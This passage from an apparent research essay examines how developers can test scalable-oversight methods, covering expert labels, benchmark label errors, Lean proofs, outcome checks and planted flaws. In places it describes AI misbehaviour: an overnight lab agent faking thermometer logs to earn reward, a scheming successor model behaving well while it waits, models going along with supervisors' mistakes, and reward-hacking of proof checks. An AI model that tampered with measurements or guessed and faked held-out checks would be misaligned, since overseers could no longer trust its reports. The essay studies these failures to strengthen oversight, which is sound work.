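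Clymer and colleagues turned 15 of the hardest shifts into a benchmark and compared seven techniques on it. The best gained 12 percentage points over an untrained baseline, on a measure where they thought the maximum was about 48 points. On six of the shifts, it did no better than chance, or barely better. No technique consistently beat the others. The models were small by today's standards, and people could judge all the tasks. It still seems right to choose test domains for their different traps, since three subjects with different traps are stronger evidence than ten subjects without a trap.

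Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked directly whether success under one shift predicts success under another. They trained language models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them repeatedly during training on seven datasets of the same task from other sources. A model that is better at the original task will tend to be better everywhere, so the researchers first removed that effect. For each outside dataset they predicted the model's score from its score on the original data, and kept the remainder:

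remainder = actual score − score predicted from the original data

They then measured whether the remainders on two datasets were correlated. A pair of datasets could be strongly positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another, and larger models showed no clearer pattern. One model scored 86% on one outside dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

Older work on images looks more encouraging. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy on shifted data closely tracked accuracy on ordinary test data across many models and shifts, including satellite and wildlife photographs. The relationship was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue slides. The two findings are compatible because Boglioni and colleagues subtracted the general quality that Miller and colleagues saw carry over. A developer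 comparing two supervision methods on one model already holds much of that general quality fixed, so the less predictable remainder matters more. But Boglioni and colleagues compared stages of training on a single type of task, with models of up to about 30 billion parameters, and supervision methods may behave more regularly.

The closest evidence on supervision methods comes from Anthropic's automated researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the project's technical account, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took two methods the agents had developed on chat data and applied them to maths and coding. The best method had recovered 97% of the performance gap on chat. Anthropic reports that it recovered 94% on maths and 47% on coding, which was still double what human researchers had achieved with earlier methods. The second-best method recovered 75% on maths but worsened performance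 on coding.

Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the runner-up's heavy reliance on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer on code than on maths. They also tried one of the leading methods on a chat task with a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and gained half a point, which was within the noise. The model's initial preferences between answers were too weak for the method to use, though the team thinks a better way of asking might have drawn them out.

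A developer can measure how strong a model's preferences are without knowing any right answers. So the developer can sometimes check whether the conditions for a method's success hold in the target domain, even when nobody can check the method's results there. Weak preferences would be a good reason to expect the method to fail, but strong ones would be less informative, since a model can be confidently wrong.

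### Labelled tasks that leave supervision nothing to do

A domain can be useless as a test even if it resembles the target and has good labels. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reports that his group at Anthropic focused its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but made little progress on them. He says the group doesn't really know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so techniques that help a supervisor reason don't help with those tasks.

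A fuzzy task with labels can still be a poor test of debate if arguing about the answer doesn't improve people's judgments. For example, people may more or less agree on which of two jokes is funnier, but a debate about the jokes probably won't improve on their first reaction. If a developer tests debate on this task and finds no gain, the result doesn't show whether debate would help with a safety report, where hours of careful argument might change a reviewer's mind.

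If Leike's guess is right, a domain is a useful test for hard fuzzy work only if careful reasoning improves people's judgements there. Otherwise, the supervision method has nothing to add. But the labels then have to come from someone who has already done that reasoning well, which is expensive and leaves more room for experts to disagree. Labels are easiest to collect for tasks people can answer quickly, where reasoning is least likely to help.

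The guess could be wrong, because the methods may have been weak or the labels too noisy to reveal a modest gain. The guess, if right, would call for new tasks, while weak methods would call for better ones and noisy labels for cleaner ones.

Leike is nevertheless optimistic about automating alignment research because he thinks researchers can make much of it measurable. For instance, they can score weak-to-strong methods by the performance gap recovered, and production models by having an AI agent try to provoke bad behaviour while another model judges the result. In Carlsmith's terms, this turns conceptual or scientific questions into number-go-up work. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such work involves many judgement calls even when it looks crisp, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the agent finds. A developer can test supervision of the scoring much more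 easily than supervision of those choices.

Leike described the models he was writing about as not "really superhuman yet", and his colleagues could still read and understand their work. If his group already lacked suitable labelled tasks, the shortage had little to do with models surpassing experts. The commenter's "moderately superhuman" level may be about right for proofs and programs, but for hard fuzzy work a developer can run short of test domains well before models reach that level.

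## Labels from human experts

A developer who needs labels for a difficult domain usually starts by paying experts. Experts can still provide reliable labels after the model starts doing better work than they do, because a label can be much better than the answer an expert would give alone. An expert can spend a week on a question, use software, argue about it with colleagues, or wait for the outcome. Often the expert only has to judge a solution, and many mathematicians can check proofs they would never have found.

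Developers can also put much more human time into each test label than into everyday supervision. A company whose agents take millions of actions a day may have a few seconds of human attention for each one. A test of a supervision method needs only a few hundred or a few thousand labelled items, so the company could give each item to three specialists for several days. The specialists could judge many actions that nobody could judge in a few seconds, so labels for testing run out only when the actions are too hard to judge even with days of work.

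### Better than a single expert

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Its makers wanted a testbed for scalable oversight, so they looked for questions that non-experts could not answer by searching the internet. According to LabIndex, a site that catalogues AI benchmarks, experts scored 65% and skilled non-experts with unlimited internet access scored 34%, where guessing would score 25%.

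The labels are far more than 65% accurate, though. Whoever writes a question can start from an answer they already know, which is easier than answering someone else's question. Two other experts then attempted each question. GPQA Diamond, the most widely used part, consists of questions where both experts agreed with the writer, or where one agreed and the other had made a demonstrable mistake.

This kind of filtering improves the labels by discarding the questions on which experts disagree. That is fine for physics problems with one right answer, but for fuzzy work, the discarded questions may be the ones the developer most needs to test. Baig and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they dropped the research proposals their experts could not confidently rank.

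The advantage of judging over producing also varies. It is large when a flaw is obvious once someone points to it, and small when the expert has to decide whether anything is missing. Bowkis and colleagues note that whole scientific fields have refused to adopt well-supported ideas, or have spent huge effort on unproductive ones, even though their experts only had to judge those ideas. They also expect AI agents to make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. The mistake takes seconds to fix, but a reviewer checking the statistics could easily miss it.

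Seeing a solution before attempting the problem can make an expert's judgement worse. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others, in which teams of people and AI did less well when the AI gave its answer and reasoning before the person had tried the problem. An expert who attempts the problem first will probably give a better label, but labelling then takes nearly as much work as solving the problem, and the expert must be able to make a serious attempt.

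### The 2022 sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues' trial, the first of its kind, used two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and QuALITY. Most MMLU questions come from practice exams for students and professionals. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so the "experts" on QuALITY were just readers with enough time to read the story.

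Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter language model, and another 100 without it. They could ask the model anything but could not retrain it. The researchers left out one person per task who did too well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) to count as a non-expert. The percentages of correct answers were:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
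| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, answers pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, even though the model was often wrong. Some asked it for individual facts before asking the whole question, and some asked about each option in a new conversation so that earlier answers wouldn't influence later ones. But they did not reach the level of the experts, and they often failed to notice when they were wrong. Pooling the four participants' answers gave the highest possible confidence on 84 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. A developer who used them as labels would have mislabeled nearly one question in five.

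The experiment was also easier than real supervision because participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that this removes one of the main difficulties, knowing when a method has become reliable enough to use. They did not think their results justified using the method where the stakes are high.

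Bowman and colleagues had trained their model to be helpful in general, not to win approval on these tasks. In the 2024 RLHF experiments described earlier, training for approval made evaluators more likely to accept wrong answers. So non-experts who get good answers from a model may get worse ones after the developer trains it on their ratings.

### Research finished after the training data ends

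For questions of research judgement, hindsight is probably the experts' greatest advantage. Specialists may be evenly split over which of two ideas will work better, but once someone has run the experiment, most of them can read the answer from a table. A developer can therefore collect research finished after the model's training data ends. The developer gives the model the problem as it stood before that research was done, and the model recommends a direction. Supervisors use the method being tested to decide whether to accept the recommendation, and the published result serves as the label.

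For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers used language models to extract examples from AI conference papers, then paid people to rewrite or remove the faulty ones among the 1,585 in the test set. Annotators earned $5 for each example. If a second annotator caught a mistake, the first lost $3 and the second gained $3. The share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the last. These were mostly errors in extracting results from the papers, and fixing them doesn't correct results that were wrong in the papers themselves.

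Completed research contains only what people have found and recognized as right. If a model recommends an approach that nobody has tried, there is no label for it, yet one would hope for such approaches from a model better than the researchers. The developer could pay someone to try the idea, but that would take as long as doing the research. Researchers also publish successes more readily than failures, so a model could do well by recognizing the kind of idea that gets published.

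Another problem is that the results have to be newer than the model's training data, so many will be too recent for anyone to have replicated them. Older results have survived more scrutiny, but the model may have read them. A developer could test an older model instead, but that wouldn't test the model it means to rely on. Even long-accepted results can be wrong. For example, physicists writing a test set in 1880 would have labeled belief in the aether as correct.

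### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions are too broad for any one expert. A heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from judgements like this one.

Suppose each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks one specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is in their field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label. A "no" rules out one option, and the developer records whether the model's answer avoided that option.

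A model that is right always avoids the option that was ruled out, provided the specialist is right too. A model that is wrong has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and has a 1 in K − 1 chance of having chosen the one that the specialist ruled out. So if the model's true accuracy is A, the share of questions on which it avoids the option is

q = 1 − (1 − A) / (K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

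With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%, and making this estimate doesn't require anyone to know the right answers.

However, each such label carries less information, so the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many to match the precision of ordinary labels. That is nearly four times as many in this example, and about 70 times as many with sixteen options and a model that is right 20% of the time.

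Yin and colleagues tested the estimate on benchmarks with known answers. The model's accuracy on the full set of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was 78.0%. Estimates from 300 partial labels averaged 77.0% but varied by about 12 points from run to run. With enough partial labels to match the precision of 300 ordinary ones, estimates averaged 75.7% and varied by about 2 points. Combining ordinary and partial labels gave 78.0%. The team also used partial labels to guide an automated search for better AI agents, and the resulting agents outperformed hand-designed ones.

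In all these tests, the researchers generated the partial labels from the known answers. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If 2% of the "no" labels rule out the right answer, a perfect model avoids the ruled-out option only 98% of the time, so its estimated accuracy is 94% with four options and 70% with sixteen. Specialists would have to be extremely reliable for the method to work with many options, although Yin and colleagues point to existing techniques for handling such noisy labels.

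The method also requires a question whose possible answers fall within different specialists' expertise. Yin and colleagues suggest debugging, where each engineer can say whether a fault comes from their part of the system. A similar approach might help with one piece of the safety report, such as working out which of eight mechanisms explains an odd result. It wouldn't help with the verdict on whether the successor is scheming, because that question has only two possible answers, and ruling one out is the same as knowing the other.

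### How often expert labels are wrong

Even the best-known expert benchmarks contain many errors. LabIndex reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 5–10% of the questions in GPQA Diamond are invalid, despite the filtering. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 specialists. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The listed answer to one question, about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, was oganesson. People have made only a few atoms of this element, and it may be neither a gas nor noble.

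*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) gives the exam makers' own estimate, which is that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. The makers recruited students from top American universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full. For biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single reviewer's dissent counted. The makers defend the lower figure because a single reviewer sometimes lacked crucial information, such as a decades-old paper that another reviewer knew about. This is a good reason to use several experts, but it also means that the measured error rate of expert labels depends on how many experts check them and how they settle disagreements.

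In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) from the Chinese technology company Alibaba had experts and AI models check every question on the exam. The team accepted 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Many of the corrections were to notation or the worked solution, so these numbers don't mean that nearly three quarters of the answers were wrong. Still, average scores rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on the corrected exam, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions where the team had changed the problem or the answer.

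Among the maths questions that didn't pass the first check, 37% of the answers were definitely wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers left between two thirds and three quarters of the answers as uncertain, partly because the team chose to be cautious in subjects without firm standards of proof. A developer looking for test domains that resemble fuzzy research would also have to choose between leaving such questions out and accepting labels that nobody can confirm.

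Part of the exam's error rate probably comes from how its makers selected difficult questions. They accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key almost always meets that condition, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and a model can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 good questions and all 50 bad ones, raising the error rate from 5% to 21%. If the model can answer 95% of the good questions, the filter keeps only about 48 of them, and more than half of the questions in the resulting test have wrong keys.

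As models improve, a larger share of their failures on a benchmark comes from mistakes by the people who wrote the questions. When researchers cleaned up a group of older, easier benchmarks question by question, they found that label errors accounted for more than half of the leading models' failures on most of them.

Developers can find many of these errors without rechecking every question. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a statistical method that flags suspicious questions for experts to review, with a language model doing a first pass. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. The method saves experts' time, but it will tend to miss flawed questions that look statistically normal because models and question writers make the same mistake.

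### What random errors cost

A test with some wrong labels can still be useful. Suppose a developer compares two supervision methods on questions with two possible answers. Supervisors answer 96% of them correctly with one method and 99% with the other. The labels are wrong on a random 10% of the questions.

A wrong label makes a right answer look wrong and a wrong answer look right. If a is a method's true accuracy and e the share of wrong labels, then

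measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The methods therefore appear to be 86.8% and 89.2% accurate. The better one still comes out ahead, but the gap has shrunk from 3 points to 2.4, and chance now affects the scores much more. The number of questions needed for each method is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two measured accuracies. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With perfect labels, the developer needs about 420 questions per method. With the noisy labels, the number is about 2,900.

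Each GPQA question took roughly two hours of skilled work, at almost $100 an hour. At that price, separate sets of questions for the two methods would cost about $170,000 with perfect labels and nearly $1.2 million with noisy ones. A developer who knows the error rate can estimate the true accuracies from the measured ones, but that doesn't recover the precision lost to the noisy labels.

A developer who tests both methods on the same questions needs far fewer of them. Only the questions on which the methods disagree affect the comparison, and a wrong label on any other question moves both scores equally. If the better method makes mistakes only where the worse one does too, the developer needs roughly 260 questions with perfect labels and 410 with noisy ones. Random errors in expert labels therefore make the test longer, but a developer who designs it well can tolerate a 10% error rate.

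The problem grows as methods improve. Distinguishing 99% accuracy from 99.9% on separate sets of questions takes about 1,100 questions per method with perfect labels and about 28,000 with the noisy ones. This matters for safety work, where a developer may want to know whether a method fails once in a hundred times or once in a thousand.

### Errors that a model can predict

So far the label errors have been random. If the same 10% of labels are instead wrong because the experts share a misconception that the model has learned, copying the experts scores higher than telling the truth, as in the earlier example of training on flawed labels. A method that gets the model to tell the truth scores 90%, and one that gets it to give the experts' answers scores 100%.

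More questions won't help, because the test measures agreement with the experts rather than correctness. About 70 questions per method would be enough to conclude wrongly, with the usual statistical confidence, that the worse method is better. Testing both methods on the same questions doesn't help either, because every disagreement between them counts in favour of the method that copies the experts.

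Zhai and colleagues found that the errors in Humanity's Last Exam fall into patterns, some of which look easy to learn. One question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft its output and keeping the parts that the first model accepts. The question asked what share of the draft the first model should be expected to accept if the two models are identical. In theory the answer is exactly 1, but the answer in the original key was less than 1, on the grounds that graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers for the same calculation. An expert who knows a lot about hardware could easily make this mistake, and a model could learn that question writers like answers that show such knowledge.

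Better labels don't remove this problem. The worry in the 2023 comment was that a model might learn to predict what humans would conclude with all the evidence they have held back for checking. If the developer gives the experts more time, better tools and hindsight, the model can learn to predict what they conclude with those advantages. It may then keep predicting the experts' conclusions in the target domain, where they have no held-back evidence.

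Nobody has shown that a model trained on excellent expert labels would fail in this way, but some parts of this failure have appeared in practice. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment found that the model corrected mistakes they pointed out but also went along with their misunderstandings. Bowkis and colleagues cite more recent cases of models producing convincing but false mathematical proofs and overstating how much of a task they had finished. Stronger experts would probably catch many of these failures.

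A developer who knows roughly how many of the experts' labels are wrong, but not which ones, can sometimes tell that a method is copying the experts' mistakes. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a method that finds the truth should score about 90%, so one that scores 96% must be reproducing some of the mistakes. But a method could also copy mistakes and still score below 90% because it gets other questions wrong, and this check would miss it.

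Corrected benchmarks allow a more direct test. When experts find that a label was wrong, the developer can check whether the model had given the original answer or the corrected one. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues revised, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the original answers 14% of the time and the corrected ones 52%. At first sight this is reassuring, because it suggests that the model was mostly not predicting the question writers' mistakes.

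There are two reasons to be careful with that result. The team used AI models' answers as evidence when deciding what to correct, which may have pulled the new labels towards what models tend to say. The exam's makers had also thrown out questions that leading models answered in line with the key, so the exam left out questions where the writer and the models shared a misconception. A developer could run a fairer test by taking a benchmark that nobody had filtered this way and comparing the model's answers with the labels before and after a panel of experts spent much longer checking them. This test would still reveal only the mistakes that the panel was good enough to find.

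## Labels that do not depend on human skill

Some labels don't depend on how skilled the experts are. A computer can check a proof that no mathematician fully understands, and a test can show whether a new battery holds its charge even if no one can explain its chemistry. If developers can keep building tests from tasks like these, labels may never run out, however capable models become. This is the strongest objection to putting a limit at "moderately superhuman" ability. How much such labels help with the safety report depends on how closely these tasks resemble it.

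### Formal proof

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a program can check each one. Many mathematicians use Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs as code. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step is valid. In *Lean*, the language's creator, de Moura, illustrates this with odd numbers. A number n is odd if some whole number k satisfies n = 2k + 1, so a proof that 3 is odd must supply such a k. The kernel accepts 1 and rejects 2. It checks a million-line proof in the same way, so people need to trust only the kernel, not whoever wrote the proof.

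On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves focus, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so cleverness can reduce the constant in the exponent but only so far. Leaving out a less important factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes at most

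2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c, which makes the hypothesis false.

Two days later, the theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By then OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, and two other theorists had posted simpler proofs. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a separate refutation with its own Lean proof, is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

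A developer could use results like this to test supervision. The model would write ordinary proofs, and supervisors without access to Lean would use debate or some other method to decide which to accept. The Lean proofs would serve as the answer key, in place of the string theorists' judgments in the commenter's test. Unlike those judgments, the Lean proofs would still be reliable if the model were better than every living mathematician.

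Formal proof can settle questions that no experiment could. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the version of the algorithm with the best bound tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input, so nobody could have found out by running the algorithm that it is faster than the hypothesis allows. The calculation also shows that the algorithm is useless in practice, which the Lean proof does not indicate.

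### Checking that it is the right theorem

Lean checks the theorem someone writes, which may not be the theorem they meant. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) treats this as the real issue, more than bugs in Lean. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as an interval including its endpoints) reaches a maximum there. If the translator forgets to require that the set contain at least one point, the formal version is false. If they mix up "some" and "every", it may only state that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same.

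Automatic checks on the statement don't solve this. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an attempt to get AI to translate whole articles into Lean. At first, an empty file passed because it contained no errors. The researchers then required a definition, and a file passed that defined the article's central concept as "True". A later file passed even though it proved only one half of an if-and-only-if theorem.

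In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested their AI agent's translations of 227 university textbook statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% as valid code, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the original, and human reviewers confirmed that most of the gap came from real translation errors. Newer models do much better. For GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a further review attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors and most of the rest to the judge's mistakes.

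People can also check the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. Szeider did this for the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that OpenAI's Lean statement was correct for the weaker bound. People can also fix the statement in advance. De Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* describes Comparator, a tool that checks a model's solution against a challenge file written by someone else. He warns that agents trained by reinforcement learning will exploit every shortcut. *ProofVMM* (2026) summarizes what experts now expect of a headline proof, including a match with a trusted statement and a check by an independent kernel. So formal proof still requires some human skill, but much less than judging the proof would.

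A Lean proof can also lead to a wrong label if the model corrects an error while translating the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the written proof used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. If a developer had used that result to label the written proof, the faulty proof would have been labelled correct, and supervisors who caught the mistake would have been scored as wrong.

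Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. For example, one intermediate estimate is stronger in the written paper than in the Lean code. They claim only that the Lean proof doesn't show the written proof is correct, not that the written proof is wrong. A developer can avoid the problem by having supervisors judge whether the theorem is true instead of whether the argument works, but reviewers of a safety report have to judge arguments.

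Formal proof also labels true claims more readily than false ones. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them in early October, 42% with a complete Lean proof. A claim without a Lean proof may be false, or true but too hard for the model. If a test contained only claims with Lean proofs, a supervisor who accepted everything would get a perfect score, so the developer also has to include claims that have been proved false in Lean.

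The amount of mathematics people can formalize is growing quickly. On 15 October, in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow explained why results about classes of computational problems are hard to formalize in Lean, even where some of the steps are "painfully obviously true". Before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of such a result, and he added that readers might want to ignore the post. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. Formal proof can therefore provide better labels than expert reviewers did, at least for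 mathematics.

A Lean proof doesn't show which theorems matter or how to interpret them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that an AI proof in his own field buries the interesting ideas deep in the paper, and he says the Lean proof gives him no understanding. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's October manuscripts "a form of raw research data". To test whether supervisors can tell important results from unimportant ones, a developer would have to go back to expert labels.

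### Outcomes

Nobody knows how to turn most useful work into a theorem, but people can often test the work by trying it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) describes how developers already train models this way on a large scale. A program runs the model's code against tests, or compares its answers with known solutions, so nobody has to inspect each response. If a model redesigns a program to run twice as fast, people can check the speed by timing it, even if no programmer understands the new design.

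An outcome labels only the cases that somebody tried. If a program gives the right output on n randomly chosen inputs, one can be 95% confident that it fails on at most about 3/n of inputs chosen the same way. Three thousand correct runs make a failure rate above one in a thousand unlikely. But if the program fails only when a user types a particular 20-letter password, random inputs will practically never trigger the failure. A reviewer worried about deliberate sabotage would be looking for this kind of flaw.

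Experiments can also be too expensive. Suppose two AI systems disagree about which of two designs would make a better large model. The developer could settle this by training both models, but few companies could afford to do that hundreds of times. Most would test the designs on small models instead, and someone would then have to judge whether the results hold for large ones.

Forecasts also have objective outcomes, and in principle a developer could use them to test judgement on almost any subject, but collecting enough of them can take too long. A single outcome is weak evidence, because an event that a model considered 90% likely may fail to happen even if 90% was a good estimate. To tell whether a model's "90%" forecasts come true 90% or 80% of the time, by the usual statistical standards, a developer needs about 85 independent outcomes. It could easily get these by forecasting tomorrow's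 weather in 85 cities, but a company that releases four models a year would need more than twenty years to get them for verdicts on whether a successor model is safe.

Most of those verdicts might never be confirmed or refuted by an outcome. A scheming successor may behave well for years while it waits for a better opportunity, so good behaviour doesn't prove the verdict right. Only a disaster, which the report is meant to prevent, would settle the question quickly.

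### Held-out measurements

People learn about outcomes through measurements, and a capable model may be able to make the measurements look right without making the world right. This is called measurement tampering. Suppose an AI agent runs a laboratory overnight and has to keep tissue samples frozen. There are five signs of whether it succeeded:

- a thermometer in the freezer
- a second thermometer among the samples
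- the freezer's electricity use
- a strip that permanently changes colour if the samples thaw
- a technician's examination of one sample in the morning

The developer rewards the agent when the two thermometers and the electricity use look right. An agent that let the samples thaw could still earn the full reward by writing false temperatures into the log and running the freezer empty. Training did not involve the strip or the technician, so the agent never learned to fool them, and they would probably reveal what had happened.

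The 2023 comment proposes this kind of check, with about five redundant measurements, some of which the developer holds back. Its main advantage is that the developer can use it in the target domain itself instead of having to find a similar one. The commenter expects it to work in many cases even for very smart models, as long as the stakes are low. A coloured strip is just as easy to read when the agent is highly capable. Low stakes matter because the developer learns of each failure only afterwards. The developer can tolerate a few spoiled samples and then change how the agent works. If the laboratory held a dangerous virus and the failure were a leak, the strip would change colour only after the virus had escaped.

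The arithmetic shows how much a held-out measurement reveals. Consider only the nights that look successful on the three measurements used in training. Let t be the share of those nights on which the agent tampered, f the chance that the strip changes colour when nothing is wrong, and d the chance that it changes colour when the agent has tampered. The share of nights on which the strip changes colour is then

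a = (1 − t)f + td

which rearranges to

t = (a − f) / (d − f)

If the strip changes colour on 11% of these nights, gives a false alarm 2% of the time and detects tampering 95% of the time, the agent tampered on about 10% of the nights. But the agent's tricks may happen to fool the strip, for example if the agent replaces thawed samples with fresh ones that have their own strips. If the strip detects only half of the tampering, the true figure is about 19%. The developer usually won't know the detection rate, but it can't exceed 100%, so the agent tampered on at least 9% of the nights. A held-out measurement therefore gives a minimum rate of tampering, and a low reading is reassuring only if the agent's tricks probably wouldn't have fooled that measurement.

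If the developer also rewarded the agent for good results from the strip and the technician, some of the tampering would stop. But any trick that faked all five measurements would earn the full reward, and training would reinforce it. The readings would improve even if the samples did not. This is why the commenter would use held-out measurements to choose between a few methods but not to train the model. A scheming model could probably guess which measurements the developer had held out and fake those too.

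This approach needs a fact that leaves several separate traces. Samples thawing and a program deleting a customer's files both leave such traces. It is much less clear what separate traces a hidden goal would leave. Honesty tests and signals inside the network could both be wrong for the same reason, so a developer who held one back would only learn whether it agreed with the other.

### Constructed answers

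A developer can also start from an answer and build a question around it, and so know the answer without being able to solve the problem. Anyone can multiply the prime numbers 10,007 and 10,009 to get 100,160,063, but someone given only the product has to search for the factors. With primes of a thousand digits, the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second, while finding the factors is far beyond anything people have managed.

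Factoring is too easy to check to be a good test of supervision, but building a problem around a known answer is also useful where checking is hard. A researcher could write a simulation of a hospital in which one particular drug interaction causes extra deaths, then give a model only the patient records and ask for the cause. Supervisors would have to weigh the model's argument against messy evidence, while the researcher would already know the answer. But the researcher has to think of the mechanism and program it, so the simulated hospital will probably contain fewer surprises than a real one.

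Planting flaws extends this to work that nobody can grade from scratch. The developer takes a piece of work, adds a mistake and records where it is. In his 2024 talk, Leike called such changes "tampers", which are unrelated to measurement tampering. The developer may not know how good the original was, but the altered version is most likely worse. This ranking is enough to test whether a supervision method prefers the better version.

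Leike described how his former team at OpenAI used planted bugs to train critic models. People inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding questions and wrote down what they had done. The team then trained a model to give helpful criticism of the answers. The model missed far fewer bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, an improvement Leike estimated was equivalent to using about 30 times as much pretraining compute. He didn't find this surprising, because the team tested the model on the same kind of planted bugs it was trained on.

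Leike thought a second experiment was the real test. People had to tell working programs from faulty ones, all written by a model, without running the code or writing tests for it. The labels came from existing tests. People did better on average with the critic's help, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and Leike called the result a "resounding 'maybe'". The two results fit a critic that is much better at finding planted bugs than natural ones, but the second experiment may also have been too noisy to detect a real benefit.

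Leike warned in the talk that making planted flaws natural is hard and matters a lot. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) discusses the general problem as external validity, which is how far a test's conclusions hold outside the test's conditions. For example, a written intelligence test might work well for people, but a dog would score zero because it can't read.

A technique from software engineering called error seeding shows how much can depend on this. Suppose a developer plants 20 flaws in a long report. Reviewers find 16 of them, along with 4 genuine flaws that nobody had planted. If genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers found 80% of both, so the report originally had about

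4 / 0.8 = 5

genuine flaws, and one remains. If genuine flaws are only half as easy to find, the reviewers found 40% of them. There were then about ten, and six remain. The reviewers' results are the same in both cases, and only knowledge of how natural the planted flaws were can distinguish them.

As a next step, Leike suggested training models to plant flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. He also described a related experiment with school maths problems, where known answers showed which solutions were wrong. An honest model tried to convince a small checking model with correct solutions, and a "sneaky" model tried to convince it with incorrect ones. As the models went through several rounds of training, people given 45 seconds to judge the honest model's solutions became faster and more accurate. However, the problems were easy, and the training had not drawn out all of the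 model's mathematical ability.

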